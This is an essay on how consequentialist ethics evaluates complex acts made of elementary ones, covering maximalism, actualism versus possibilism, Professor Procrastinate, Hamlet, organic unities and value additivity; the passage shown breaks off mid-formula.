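# Evaluating complex acts made of many elementary acts: value, search and verification for an agent that seeks the best

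## Elementary acts, complex acts and the three questions they raise

An agent that seeks the best ranks the acts available to it by how good their outcomes would be, and aims for one that no other would beat. Utilitarians hold that such a ranking determines which act is right, and economists and computer scientists build models of agents that use one to choose. In *Opting for the Best*, the philosopher Douglas Portmore calls the bare principle of choosing the best option perhaps the least controversial principle about what people ought to do.

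An agent rarely chooses between single, isolated acts. A doctor chooses a course of treatment, a charity chooses a set of grants, and a family plans a house move that involves forty errands. Each of these consists of smaller acts that can help or spoil one another. Even people who agree completely about what matters can go wrong when choosing between such combinations.

An *elementary act* is an act that the agent treats as a single unit in the choice at hand. A *complex act* is a combination or ordered sequence of elementary acts, evaluated as a whole. E is the set of n elementary acts under consideration, and S is a selection from it. An *option* is any act, elementary or complex, that the agent can perform and compares with others. The *value function* v assigns each complex act S a number v(S), the goodness of its outcome. An *optimising agent* aims at an option with the highest value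 available; if several tie, any of them will do.

Suppose a patient needs one of two drugs, A or B, which are lethal together. With invented numbers, giving neither drug is worth 0, giving either one alone is worth 10, and giving both is worth −100. Adding the separate values would give 20 for the pair. Value is *additive* when such a sum is always correct. The shortfall of 120 here is an *interaction*, a part of the whole's value that the smaller parts do not account for.

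### What counts as elementary

Which acts count as elementary depends on the decision at hand. When someone writes a report, the unit can be a keystroke, a word, a page or the whole report. An editor deciding which of five reports to commission doesn't need to consider keystrokes, while a typist racing against the clock may care mostly about them.

Redescribing an act is easily confused with decomposing it into smaller acts. *Act individuation and basic acts*, a set of teaching notes, explains that on a coarse-grained view of action, "typing on the laptop" and "producing a handout" can refer to the same act, much as two phrases can refer to one laptop. A decomposable act, by contrast, has smaller acts as parts. Portmore's *Glossary* calls these compound acts and gives assembling a model aeroplane and chewing gum while walking as examples. It also defines a *minimal act*, such as placing a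 bet, as one that an agent cannot stop short of completing once it has begun, though most choices don't need to be broken down that far.

Coarse units hide options, so an editor who compares only whole reports will never consider the second report with its last chapter cut. Very fine units can describe acts that are not options. Portmore (2015), in *Maximalism and Rational Control*, points out that a person can decide whether to punch a bag softly or hard, but cannot decide to hit it with exactly 100.0002 newtons of force. A punch of exactly that force can happen, but it is not an option because the agent does not control whether it happens. For such reasons, Portmore argues in *What Are Our Options?* that which option is best depends on how broadly or narrowly one defines the options.

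### Combinations, plans and policies

Some complex acts are made of elementary acts whose order doesn't matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) retells the case of a teacher who should open the classroom window for air and shut the door against noise. Whichever he does first, the pupils get both benefits. A complex act of this kind is a *combination*, and a list of its members describes it fully.

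A *plan* is a complex act whose elementary acts the agent carries out in a fixed order. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, work with a version from automated planning, the branch of computer science in which programs work out sequences of actions. A state lists the facts that hold at a moment. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and an effect, which changes some of the facts. Starting from state s₀, action a₁ leads to s₁, action a₂ leads from there to s₂, and so on up to s_k. If a precondition fails when its action's turn comes, the agent cannot carry out the sequence at all. Otherwise the value of the plan is the value of the state in which it ends:

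v(a₁, …, a_k) = the sum of u(f) over all facts f that hold in s_k,

where u(f) is the goodness or badness of a single fact. The same actions in another order may end in a different state, or break off halfway.

In that model, events outside the agent's control, such as a runaway trolley rolling forward, happen at times known in advance. The agent learns nothing along the way, so it needs only a plan, which is a fixed list of steps. When the agent does learn something, it can do better with a *policy*, a rule that assigns an act to each possible situation. For example, it might test a well, then drink from it if the water is clean and walk to the river if it is not. With two possible acts at each of two steps, there are four plans. If the agent makes one yes-or-no observation between the steps, there are eight policies, because each of the two first acts can be combined with any of four ways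 of matching a second act to the answer. A plan is a policy that ignores the answer, so if observing has no drawbacks, the best policy is never worse than the best plan.

### A costly first step

An agent that judges each elementary act alone can miss acts that are good only in combination. Suppose a village clinic can buy a refrigerator and can order a vaccine that spoils in the heat. The refrigerator alone is worth −5, because it costs money and cools nothing important. The vaccine alone is worth −3, because it spoils. Together they are worth 40. An agent that considers the acts one at a time and rejects any that makes things worse will reject both.

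Lindner and colleagues make the same point about utilitarian reasoning in general. If every action in a plan had to be justified by itself, an agent could never take a step that temporarily lowers utility, even when that step is needed to get to the best reachable state. They therefore judge the plan by its final state. This rule may be too lenient about early harms, because it ignores suffering that has ended by the final state unless the modeller adds a fact to that state to record it.

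But the refrigerator is worth buying only if somebody later orders the vaccine. If the clinic's manager never does, buying the refrigerator was a waste, even though it was the first step of an excellent plan.

### One act or a series of later choices

Philosophers usually discuss this danger through the case of Professor Procrastinate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith. In a common version, an editor invites him to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, second best if he declined, and worst if he accepted and never wrote it. He is able to write it, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off. Is "accept and write" something he can choose today?

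In November 2009, Portmore and Richard Chappell argued on Chappell's blog about whether a moral theory must judge sequences as well as single acts. Portmore had been circulating a book manuscript in which he held that it must. In his two-drug example, the doctor may give A and may give B but may not give both, so each act can be permissible even though the pair is not. Chappell (2009), in *Portmore on Possibilism*, replied that the acts look innocent only because their descriptions leave out the circumstances. He argued that once the patient has had A, giving B is plainly wrong, and no further verdict is needed. A few days later, Chappell (2009), in *Ethics without Act-Sequences*, added the example of drinking and driving. He took people who condemn it to mean that one should not drive when drunk, and could not see what further wrong there was in the sequence itself.

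Evaluating each act in context gives the same total as evaluating the acts as a whole. After A, giving B is worth v({A, B}) − v({A}) = −100 − 10 = −110, and adding this to the 10 for A gives the −100 for the pair. The two methods differ before the doctor has given anything. The value of the first step then depends on what follows it, and one has to decide whether to count what will follow or what could follow.

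Portmore next suggested that a person can intend a whole sequence in the way one intends a simple act. Chappell (2009), in *Actualism and Complex Actions*, accepted this for some sequences. Firing a gun or driving to the store takes many movements over time, but one decision now is enough for the agent to perform them all, so the whole is a complex action that the agent can choose now. Other sequences are mere series of later choices. The agent will be able to take each step when its time comes, but no decision made now settles them all. For a Procrastinate who reliably fails to act on his good intentions, "accept and write" is a mere series, and he should treat his future self as he would another person who will not cooperate.

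Chappell also allowed for intentions that may or may not hold, and proposed judging those by expected value. With invented values for this case, a written review is worth 10, declining is worth 4, and accepting without writing is worth −6. If p is the chance that Procrastinate writes, accepting is worth 10p − 6(1 − p). This exceeds 4 only when p is above 0.625, so at even odds he should decline.

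Portmore objected that this makes reasons too scarce. If there can be reasons only for effective intentions, then someone who intended to exercise this afternoon and failed never had a reason to intend it, however much good the exercise would have done. Chappell replied that one can choose only among things one can bring about by choosing, and that nobody who knows she will not do something can reasonably intend to do it. If someone who later fails had good grounds to expect that her intention would hold, it was still reasonable when she formed it. Portmore found the point about knowledge very compelling. By the end of the thread he said that he had come a lot closer to Chappell's position, though he expected some differences to remain.

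Portmore's later work, *Maximalism and Rational Control*, supports this. It uses present control as the test of whether something is an option, and defends the test with the example of Saru, a five-year-old playing with a keyboard. Millions of lives depend on an email that explains how to cure cancer. Typing it would take about ten thousand keystrokes, and Saru can make each one when it is due. If that were enough to make the whole sequence an option, Saru would have the option of curing cancer and be answerable for not doing so, which is absurd. He lacks present control over writing the email because nothing he can do or intend now would lead to it.

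By the same test, if a resolution Procrastinate made today would hold, "accept and write" is an option and he ought to accept. If nothing he does today would lead him to write, it is not an option and he ought to decline. In a variant Portmore describes, the professor has an arrangement with a colleague that whenever he copies her on an email accepting a task, he bets her ten thousand dollars that he will do it. Copying her is a trivial elementary act, but adding it turns a series he could not rely on himself to complete into a sequence he can choose. Chappell also counts such resolutions and commitments among a person's present options.

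They still differ over which kind of control matters. Chappell's 2009 test is whether the agent can form an intention that would be effective. Portmore thinks this sort of test is too strict, and gives the example of a genius who overthinks an easy problem in a mathematics exam and gets it wrong. He tried and failed, yet the right answer was surely open to him. Portmore therefore relies on the agent's capacity to respond to reasons. For long sequences, the two views have much the same practical result. A sequence is one option when what the agent can do or resolve now is enough to bring about the rest. Otherwise, the later steps belong in the forecast of what will happen, along with the weather and other people's behaviour.

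### Three questions about the whole

Once it is clear which complex acts are open to the agent, the next question is how the whole act gets its value. In the clinic example, two acts that would each cause a small loss alone produced a large gain together. In the patient example, two treatments that would each work as a cure alone were fatal together. The values of the elementary acts taken singly may therefore be almost no guide to v(S), the value of the whole.

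A second question is how the agent can find the best whole. The clinic had four combinations to check. Each additional optional elementary act doubles the number, so checking them all soon becomes impractical.

The last question is how to verify that the chosen complex act is the best. Lindner and colleagues count a plan as permissible on utilitarian grounds only if its final state is at least as good as every other state the agent could have reached. This is hard to verify because running through a plan once gives the value of that plan, but the condition also covers all the plans that nobody ran.

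Philosophical argument can clarify what counts as an option and reveal conflicting principles. Mathematical proof can establish what is true whenever the stated assumptions hold. Experiments can measure how people and programs choose in the cases tested, and a working system can show whether a method works with real data and deadlines in at least one setting.

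## Which acts should be compared with which

An agent that wants the best act has to compare its options, but they overlap. The teacher in the stuffy, noisy classroom can open the window, and he can also open the window and shut the door. Opening the window and shutting the door is one way of opening the window, so it would be odd to make him choose between the two options.

### Castañeda's contradiction

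In 1968 the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda argued in a short article that utilitarianism contradicts itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument has two premises. The first, from utilitarianism, is that a person ought to do an act if and only if it would bring about a greater balance of good over bad than any alternative open to her. The second, from deontic logic (the logic of "ought" and "may"), is that if a person ought to do both A and B, then she ought to do A and she ought to do B.

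1. Opening the window and shutting the door would together do more good than anything else he can do.
2. By the utilitarian premise, he ought to do both.
3. By the logical premise, he ought to open the window, and he ought to shut the door.
4. By the utilitarian premise again, opening the window must do more good than any alternative, including shutting the door.
5. For the same reason, shutting the door must do more good than opening the window.

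Steps 4 and 5 cannot both be true. Castañeda blamed the words "only if" in the utilitarian premise, which allow the inference from "he ought to open the window" to "opening the window is better than everything else", and he proposed deleting them. This removes the contradiction, and utilitarians can still hold that the best act is obligatory, but they lose their test for when an act is not obligatory. Castañeda thought it an open question whether they could find another.

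Lars Bergström argued instead that step 4 compares the wrong acts. Two acts are alternatives only if doing one rules out doing the other, and the teacher can both open the window and shut the door. An act and a more specific version of it are not alternatives either. Opening the window slowly is a way of opening the window, so nobody has to choose between them.

The philosophers Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal tried to rescue the utilitarian premise by attaching times to the acts, so that A is the best thing to do at the earlier time and B is the best at the later one. Harold Zellner answered with the case of a lecturer, Tom. It would be best if Tom commuted to campus and taught his classes, second best if he lent his car to two people so that they could go on a date, and worst if he commuted and then skipped class. But if he commuted, he would skip class. Commuting is therefore not the best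 thing Tom can do at that hour, although it belongs to the best sequence. Adding times does not solve the problem, because the value of commuting depends on what Tom would do afterwards.

### Hamlet's two lists

If alternatives must exclude one another, they can be put on a list where the agent can do at most one of the acts and cannot avoid doing at least one. *Binary act consequentialism* (Gustafsson 2024) calls such a list an alternative-set. Most situations have many alternative-sets, and using a different one can reverse the verdict.

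In an example from Bergström, Hamlet is deciding whether to go on living and whether to marry Ophelia. Gustafsson assigns the values: 3 for living and marrying her, 2 for not living, and 1 for living without marrying her. Hamlet can marry her, but he will live without doing so.

If the list contains only "live" and "do not live", Hamlet ought not to live. He will not marry if he lives, so living leads to an outcome of value 1 and not living to an outcome of value 2. When the list is "live and marry", "live and do not marry" and "do not live", the best act is to live and marry, and not living is wrong. Both lists meet Gustafsson's conditions. Philosophers call this the *problem of act versions*. An act like living has versions with very different outcomes, and whether we judge it right or wrong depends on whether the list separates them.

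Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter proposed keeping both lists, using one to answer what Hamlet ought to do now and the other to answer whether he ought to do a particular act. They saw no harm in incompatible instructions from different lists. Gustafsson replies that this is plainly inconsistent, since not living comes out both wrong and not wrong. Distinguishing two senses of "ought" avoids the inconsistency, but one still has to explain why each sense goes with its own kind of list.

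### What the agent would do and what the agent could do

Living ranks lower on the short list only because it scores 1 there, based on what Hamlet would actually do if he lived. If the score were based on the best he could do, living would score 3.

In 1986, Jackson and Pargetter named the two ways of scoring. On *actualism*, the value of an act is the value of what would happen if the agent did it, including everything else the agent would do at the same time or later. On *possibilism*, an agent ought to do an act if it belongs to the best course open to her over the rest of her life. Gustafsson shows that the choice of list hardly matters for a possibilist. Living gets the score of its best version, which is living and marrying. Living therefore beats not living on the short list, and living and marrying beats it on the long list, so Hamlet ought to live and to marry.

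This is a simple solution to the problem of act versions, but it has a drawback, which the case of Professor Procrastinate illustrates. He would accept an invitation to write a review and then never write it. Possibilism implies that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course he could follow, even though accepting would lead to the worst outcome. Many readers can accept this implication when only a review is at stake. But possibilism also implies that he ought to agree in a version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he agrees to comment on a student's paper, fails to do so, and the student dies as a result.

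Possibilists answer by distinguishing an unqualified "ought" from a qualified one. Procrastinate ought, without qualification, to accept and write, but given that he will not write, he ought to decline. They treat advice similarly. Fred Feldman imagined a child who always does the opposite of what he is told, and who ought to turn right because hundreds of lives depend on it. Nobody should tell the child to turn right, but he still ought to do so. This position is consistent, but for someone deciding today on a firm forecast of his own behaviour, the qualified "ought" alone determines what to choose, and it agrees with actualism.

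Actualism has the opposite problem, because it lets bad character serve as an excuse. Suppose a murderer could easily kill nobody today or tomorrow. But if he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow, and if he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today. Possibilism is lenient in other cases. Apathetic Andy could give his spare money to charity tomorrow whether he spends this evening playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, but he would give it only if he reads. Possibilism permits him to play, because playing and then giving is among the best courses open to him, whereas actualism can require him to read.

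Portmore's test of present control leads to a position called *securitism*. A fact about the agent's other conduct counts as fixed only if the agent has no present control over it, so whether Procrastinate ought to accept depends on whether he would carry out a resolution made now. Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, also uses this idea to explain why people disagree about the case. Jackson and Pargetter say that Procrastinate would put the review off, but not whether he could prevent this by resolving now to write it.

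Securitism treats the murderer the same way. If he can resolve now to kill nobody on either day, he ought to do that, and his own plans for tomorrow are no excuse. If no resolution would hold, securitism gives the same verdict as actualism and faces the same complaint about bad character. It reduces the number of such cases but does not eliminate them. Hamlet's case is not one of them, because he can settle both living and marrying in a single decision. His not marrying is therefore not a fixed fact, and he ought to live and marry.

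### Maximalism: from the whole to the parts

An agent that knows which acts are options still needs a way to judge options that overlap. *Maximalism* is the view that only fully specified acts, which leave nothing further to choose, should be compared directly. In Portmore's terms, one option entails another if the agent has no option of doing the first without the second. For example, baking a pumpkin pie entails baking a pie. An option is maximal if no other option entails it, except options equivalent to it in every way that matters.

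On this view, a maximal option is permissible if and only if it has whatever feature makes acts right, which for an optimising agent means that no other maximal option has a better outcome. A less specific act is permissible if and only if some permissible option entails it. Portmore may bake a pie because he may bake a pumpkin pie, and he may bake a pumpkin pie because he may bake one and take it to his family's Thanksgiving dinner. This continues until the description leaves nothing open, and only the option described at that point is assessed by its outcome. A more specific act is not permissible just because it entails a permissible, less specific one. A father may feed his daughter, but it does not follow that he may feed her shards of glass.

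Hamlet has three maximal options, and the best is to live and marry. That option entails both living and marrying, so each is permissible. No other maximal option is permissible, so he ought to do both. The same reasoning removes Castañeda's contradiction. The teacher ought to open the window because the best maximal option includes doing so, and this doesn't require opening the window to be better than shutting the door.

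Portmore's case of Dr. Singh shows that an act can be permissible as part of a larger act even when it would lead to a bad outcome. Drugs A and B together would cure her patient of a painful condition. Either drug alone would kill him, and with neither he would be in pain for life. Dr. Singh has a grudge against him and intends to give him just one. If she gave him either drug, she would not give him the other, so either injection would lead to his death. Yet she ought to give him both, and she cannot do so without giving him A. The justification for giving A must therefore come from giving both drugs, not from anything that giving A would lead to, much as the reason to buy the clinic's refrigerator came from the vaccine.

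Portmore turns such examples into a proof that three claims are inconsistent:

- An option is permissible if and only if its outcome is the best available, at least where no other moral consideration points elsewhere.
- If an option is permissible, so is every option it entails.
- Sometimes the option with the best outcome entails an option whose own outcome is not the best.

Dr. Singh's two injections are permissible by the first two claims but impermissible by the first and third. Portmore keeps the last two claims and limits the first to maximal options. Campbell Brown points out in *Maximalism and the structure of acts* (2018) that Kantians, not just consequentialists, may face this clash. A Kantian who takes permissible acts to be those that conform to a universalisable maxim may face it if an act can conform to such a maxim while an act it implies does not.

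Maximalism permits the parts of an act because it permits the whole, so permission to do one part is not enough to guide an agent. Dr. Singh may give drug A, but if she is told only that and acts on it, she kills her patient. An agent who uses maximalism therefore has to keep track of the whole act while carrying out its parts. It also has to compare fully specified acts, and there can be very many of them.

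### Comparing combinations

In 2014 Gustafsson objected that maximalism can miss a difference that matters. Portmore retells the case as a game with two boxes. A player first decides whether to take part, and later takes either a transparent box or both boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. For all she knows at first, the other box holds a large debt. In fact it holds $1 if she intended to take both boxes when she agreed to play, and $1,000,001 if she did not. Before taking anything, she learns that it holds one of these two sums. A player who agrees to play but waits for this news before deciding to take both boxes gets $1,001,001. A player who decided to take both when she agreed to play gets $1,001.

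Both players agree to take part, and each takes both boxes. If only acts count as options, a maximalist has one option here where there should be two, and cannot require the player to wait.

Gustafsson's own proposal, *combinative consequentialism*, compares exhaustive combinations of acts. Each combination contains all the acts the agent would perform together in the situation and no others. This lets him distinguish settling one step now from settling both. He first identifies the best combination, and an individual act is then obligatory if the agent cannot do everything required without it. Hamlet's best combination includes living and marrying, so he ought to do each, whatever he is actually going to do.

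Portmore answers that maximal options should include forming intentions as well as acting. Agreeing while intending to take both boxes is then a different option from agreeing and leaving the question open, and a maximalist can require the player to wait. This handles the case, but it means that some options are things nobody can do at will. Portmore accepts this, and argues that people also have obligations to remember an anniversary or to believe what the evidence supports, which they don't do at will either.

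### Comparing an act only with not doing it

By 2024 Gustafsson was defending a different view, *binary act consequentialism*, which has few supporters and which he traces back to Jeremy Bentham. It says that an agent ought to do a voluntary act if and only if its outcome is better than the outcome of not doing it, and that the act is wrong if and only if its outcome is worse. The test applies to every voluntary act, including complex ones, and Gustafsson combines it with actualism.

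For Hamlet, living leads to 1 and not living to 2, so he ought not to live. Marrying leads to 3 and not marrying to 1, so he ought to marry. Living and marrying leads to 3 and not doing both leads to 1, so he ought to do both. He cannot follow all three conclusions, because he cannot marry Ophelia unless he lives.

Bergström thought this broke the rule that "ought" implies "can". Gustafsson replies that strictly it does not, because Hamlet can do each of the things he ought to do, though he cannot do all of them. Erik Carlson's objection is harder to answer. He argues that a moral theory should be able to guide a person who knows all the relevant facts, and a person told both to do something and not to do it has no guidance. Gustafsson answers that one can avoid violating an obligation either by fulfilling it or by acting so that it never exists. If Hamlet lived and married, living would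 lead to 3, and he would have no obligation not to live.

This makes the verdict on living depend on what Hamlet does, and Carlson objects to that as well. To know what he ought to do, Hamlet would have to know what he is going to do, and nobody can deliberate about a choice whose result he already knows. According to Gustafsson, Hamlet needs to know only the values of the combinations he could perform. If he performs the best one, he does nothing wrong. If some act x in it were wrong, not doing x would have had a better outcome and so would have belonged to a better combination, but there is none. Gustafsson thinks the verdicts of Carlson's own theory also depend on what the agent does, and Bykvist (2002), in *Alternative actions and the spirit of consequentialism*, argued that Carlson's theory is not act-consequentialist at all.

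The proof is sound, given its assumption that the values of the combinations do not depend on which one Hamlet performs. Gustafsson notes that, by the same reasoning, an agent does something wrong on the binary view exactly when she does something wrong on the combinative view. But the proof also shows how little the separate verdicts help, since Hamlet decides what to do by looking up the best whole act.

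Separate verdicts can even mislead. In Holly Smith's case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends, Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. Suppose that keeping her lane and speed is worth 10. Changing lanes, which is illegal there, is worth 4 if she accelerates and 2 if she does not. Accelerating without changing lanes is worth −100, because she hits the truck. Jones is in fact going to change lanes without accelerating. If she stayed in lane, she would not accelerate, so the result would be worth 10 instead of 2, and she ought to stay in lane. If she accelerated, she would still change lanes, so the result would be worth 4 instead of 2, and she ought to accelerate. Unlike Hamlet, Jones can act on both obligations together, and if she does, she crashes. A defender of the binary view can correctly point out that "stay in lane and accelerate" is itself wrong, since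 not doing it would be better, but Jones has to check that verdict before she acts on the verdicts about its parts.

In an example from Jacob Ross, Ace is about to give his small granddaughter a glass of arsenic by accident. He could instead give her water, or he could give her drain cleaner, bleach or ammonia, each of which would injure her badly without killing her. Because he would otherwise give her arsenic, the binary view implies that he ought to give her drain cleaner, that he ought to give her bleach, and that he ought to give her ammonia. Gustafsson replies that a conscientious agent considers everything she ought to do, and that Ace avoids all wrongdoing only by giving water. He adds that the problem comes from actualism, since maximalists who are also actualists reach the same kind of verdict when the choices come one after another. That is a fair point about sequences of choices.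 But when Ace makes a single choice, the problem comes from the binary view, since a maximalist can say simply that he ought to give her water and that the other drinks are wrong.

Gustafsson also argues for his view from the meanings of "ought" and "wrong". It seems true by definition that one ought to do an act if and only if not doing it is wrong. Suppose the relevant list contains three or more acts, and x is the best. Then not doing x should be wrong. But the acts on a list must exclude one another, and the other acts are already ways of not doing x, so "not doing x" can't be on the list. A maximalist must therefore call it wrong for some reason other than its outcome, and ends up with two accounts of what makes an act wrong. A list can include both x and not-x only if it contains no other acts.

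The argument is neat, but maximalists may not mind its conclusion. Portmore had already argued, against an earlier worry, that a derived account is right for unspecific acts. Whether someone may brush his teeth depends on whether he has a permissible way to do it, and he doesn't if the only brush available has wire bristles. On this view, it isn't odd that "brush your teeth" gets its status from a more specific act.

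Nair's *Three Forms of Actualist Direct Consequentialism* examines a third possibility, a rule found in G. E. Moore. An agent ought to do an act if and only if its outcome is better than that of every act she cannot do along with it. Each act therefore has its own set of rivals, and there is no single list. On this rule Procrastinate ought to accept and write, but he has no obligation to accept and none to decline. Hamlet ought to live and marry, but he has no obligation to live and none not to live. Nair proves that the rule never produces two obligations that the agent cannot fulfil together, and the rule is compatible with the definition Gustafsson relies on. So an actualist can judge each act by its own outcome without accepting conflicting obligations, but must give up the inference from "he ought to accept and write" to "he ought to accept". All three actualist rules that Nair studies,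 including the binary one, invalidate that inference, and Nair counts this as a drawback.

### Whether anyone can comply

Gustafsson's defence of the binary view assumed that the values of Hamlet's combinations do not depend on which one he performs. Some years earlier, in *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?*, Gustafsson (2019) had argued that the values of acts can depend on which act is performed, and that an agent may then be unable to comply with act consequentialism.

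Suppose a selfish graduate is choosing between investment banking and voluntary work. She will choose banking, get rich and do little good with the money, an outcome with a value of 1. Voluntary work would have a value of 2, so banking is wrong. But she would have chosen voluntary work only if she were less selfish, and a less selfish person who went into banking would give a great deal away, which would have a value of 3. So if she did choose voluntary work, banking would be better, and voluntary work would be wrong. She therefore acts wrongly whichever she chooses.

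The choice does not cause the change in her character. On this view, a person could have chosen differently only if something beforehand had been different, plausibly her motives. One can resist this view by holding everything before the choice fixed and imagining a tiny miracle that changes the decision. The best alternative to voluntary work would then be the banking career she actually has, worth 1, and voluntary work would be right. Gustafsson objects that this evaluates voluntary work by imagining someone who chooses it against her own judgement, when all her beliefs and desires favour banking.

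Another solution is to count selfish banking and generous banking as different acts. Generous banking would be right if she did it, but as things stand she cannot. She could do it only if she were the kind of person who would choose voluntary work, and voluntary work would then be wrong for her because generous banking would be available.

The argument depends heavily on how one decides which imagined situation is closest to the real one, and philosophers disagree about that. It also shows only that such cases are possible, and gives no reason to think they are common. Gustafsson observes that they are as troublesome for maximalism as for the binary view, and he expects possibilism to face a version too. They cannot arise for an agent whose value function assigns each complex act one number that stays the same whichever act the agent chooses. If there are finitely many options, at least one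 then has the highest number, and the agent complies by doing it, although the agent may not be able to tell which option that is.

### How much an invented case can settle

If Hamlet's story is coherent, it proves that certain principles cannot all be true, just as one counterexample refutes a general claim in mathematics. This is the main use of the case, and it doesn't depend on anyone having strong feelings about Hamlet. Castañeda's argument and the case of Dr. Singh's injections can be used in the same way.

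The proof of inconsistency does not settle which principle to give up. Portmore keeps the principle that what a permissible act entails is also permissible. Jackson and Pargetter rejected the corresponding principle for "ought", largely because it seemed obvious to them that Procrastinate should not accept. That intuition is much weaker evidence than the proof. People's reactions get stronger when a student's life is at stake, although the structure of the choice is the same. They also vary with the subject. Christopher Woodard describes a nervous flyer who would not board if she bought a plane ticket, and thinks she plainly should not buy one. He takes this to count against possibilism in moral cases as well, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that intuitions about cases of self-interest are at best mixed.

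In the stories, the reader also knows what the agent would do next, which real agents rarely know about themselves. A real Procrastinate has only his record to go on. If nine of his last ten promised reviews never appeared, he can learn more from that about whether to accept than from another variation on the story.

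## When a complex act is worth the sum of its parts

Maximalists compare whole acts, so an agent that follows them needs a value for every whole act. The easiest way to get one would be to evaluate the elementary acts separately and add up the results. If value is additive and the agent can combine its acts freely, it finds the best whole act by doing every elementary act that has a positive value by itself and leaving out the rest. It then needs only one value per elementary act instead of one per combination.

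### Bentham's sum

Jeremy Bentham set out the classic method of adding up goods and bads in the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He starts with one person whose interests the act affects and lists every pleasure and pain that the act first produces, then every pleasure and pain that follows from those. Each counts for more the more intense, lasting, certain and near it is. He subtracts the pains from the pleasures to get the balance for that person, does the same for everyone else affected, and adds up the balances. He did not expect anyone to follow this procedure before every moral judgement, but he thought that a judgement becomes more exact the closer it comes to doing so.

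Bentham adds up pleasures and pains, not acts. For the two drugs that each cure a patient but are lethal together, he would list the consequences of giving both, including the patient's death, and reach a terrible total. Combining the separate lists for each drug given alone would leave out the death. Value can therefore be additive over the pleasures and pains in an outcome without being additive over the acts that produce it.

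### Organic unities

Other philosophers doubt that even the goods within an outcome add up. Moore (1903) wrote in the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts". He called a whole *organic* if its intrinsic value, the value it has in itself apart from its effects, differs from the sum of the intrinsic values of its parts. Philosophers now call such wholes *organic unities*.

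Moore's example is the experience of seeing something beautiful. A beautiful object that nobody ever sees has little value or none. Consciousness by itself can't be worth much either, because it is also part of experiences that are worthless or bad. Yet being conscious of a beautiful object is very good, so the whole is worth much more than the sum of its parts.

He insisted that the parts keep their own values inside the whole. The number of two stones is two, but neither stone is two, and in the same way a valuable whole does not make each of its parts valuable. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, in a passage that the blog Atheist Ethicist (2019) quotes, reads Moore as adding a further value that the whole has "as a whole". For two parts A and B,

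v(AB) = v(A) + v(B) + the value of AB as a whole.

Heathwood (2013) collects more examples in *Organic Unities*. Many people think a life that gets steadily better is preferable to one that gets steadily worse, even if the two contain equally good days in reverse order. Another example is malicious pleasure. Suppose one person's suffering is worth −10 and another person's pleasure at seeing it is worth 4. Adding them gives −6, so the pleasure would be an improvement on the suffering alone. Moore thought the combination was at least as bad as the suffering alone. He also thought that punishing a wicked person can improve matters, although it adds one bad thing, suffering, to another, wickedness.

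Defenders of addition have replies to these cases. Variety and improvement usually have good effects, such as preventing boredom, and Fred Feldman suggests that these effects may be enough to explain why people prefer lives that contain them. Kant held that happiness is good only in a person of good will, and a defender could similarly say that malicious pleasure has no value to begin with. Michael Zimmerman argues that "being pleased" is too incomplete a description to have any value, and that only being pleased about something in particular can be good or bad.

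In the case of malicious pleasure, these replies may not affect which act an agent chooses. Moore could value the pleasure at 4 and subtract at least 4 for the combination, while the Kantian values the pleasure at 0. If both reach a total of −10, they disagree only about whether to assign the loss to the combination or to the pleasure itself.

Moore's distinction between a part and a means matters more here. A good whole cannot exist without its parts. A means is necessary only because of how the world works, and nothing of value would be missing if the same good came about without it. In the clinic example, the refrigerator is a means to the patients' health, not a part of what is good about it, so its strong interaction with the vaccine does not require organic unity. Acts can interact through their effects even if Moore was wrong about all his examples.

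### The additive fallacy

Philosophers run into similar trouble when they try to isolate what makes acts right or wrong. In 1975 James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him drown. Smith's behaviour seems no worse than Jones's, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

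Kagan (1988) objected to this kind of argument in *The additive fallacy*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, Rachels must assume that a factor which matters at all makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan argued that this in turn assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. He pointed out that in another pair of cases, also alike except that one is a killing and the other a letting die, the killing seems far worse. By Rachels's reasoning, killing would then be both worse and not worse than letting die. Kagan also asked why the factors should add up and not, for instance, multiply.

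Suppose the factors multiply. Let the badness of a death be 10 × a × b, where a is 2 for killing and 1 for letting die, and b is 1 if the victim is innocent and 0 if he is a murderous attacker whom the agent cannot stop in any other way. With an innocent victim, the badness is 20 for killing and 10 for letting die. With an attacker, it is 0 for both, so someone who compares only cases with attackers may wrongly conclude that the difference between killing and letting die never matters. Frances Kamm defends a principle of this general kind, which says that a property can have different effects in different contexts.

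This shows only that one pair of cases can't settle whether killing is worse in all the others. Similarly, an agent that has measured what an elementary act adds in one setting can't assume that it will add the same amount in another.

### Choosing different parts

When the values of the parts don't sum to the value of the whole, one can often choose other parts whose values do. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) takes an example from Graham Oddie, in which Kant thinks that happiness makes things better when the person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. Brown assigns 6 to a virtuous and happy person, 4 to a virtuous and unhappy one, 2 to a vicious and unhappy one, and 0 to a vicious and happy one. Happiness adds 2 if the person is virtuous and subtracts 2 if the person is vicious, so it has no single value to add to the value of virtue.

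Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, replies that the list of parts omits something Kant cared about, that people get what they deserve. If virtue is worth 4 and getting what one deserves is worth 2, the sums are 4 + 2, 4 + 0, 0 + 2 and 0 + 0, which match Brown's numbers exactly. Similarly, Schwarz likes cycling and listening to music, but not both at once, because he also cares about being able to focus. He treats a failure of addition as a sign that the list is incomplete.

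Brown proves that some list always works. Take n complete outcomes W₁, …, Wₙ with any values whatever, and let T be the total of those values. The parts are the denials "not W₁", "not W₂" and so on, since denying every outcome but one leaves just that one. In a simplified form of Brown's formula, "not Wⱼ" gets the value

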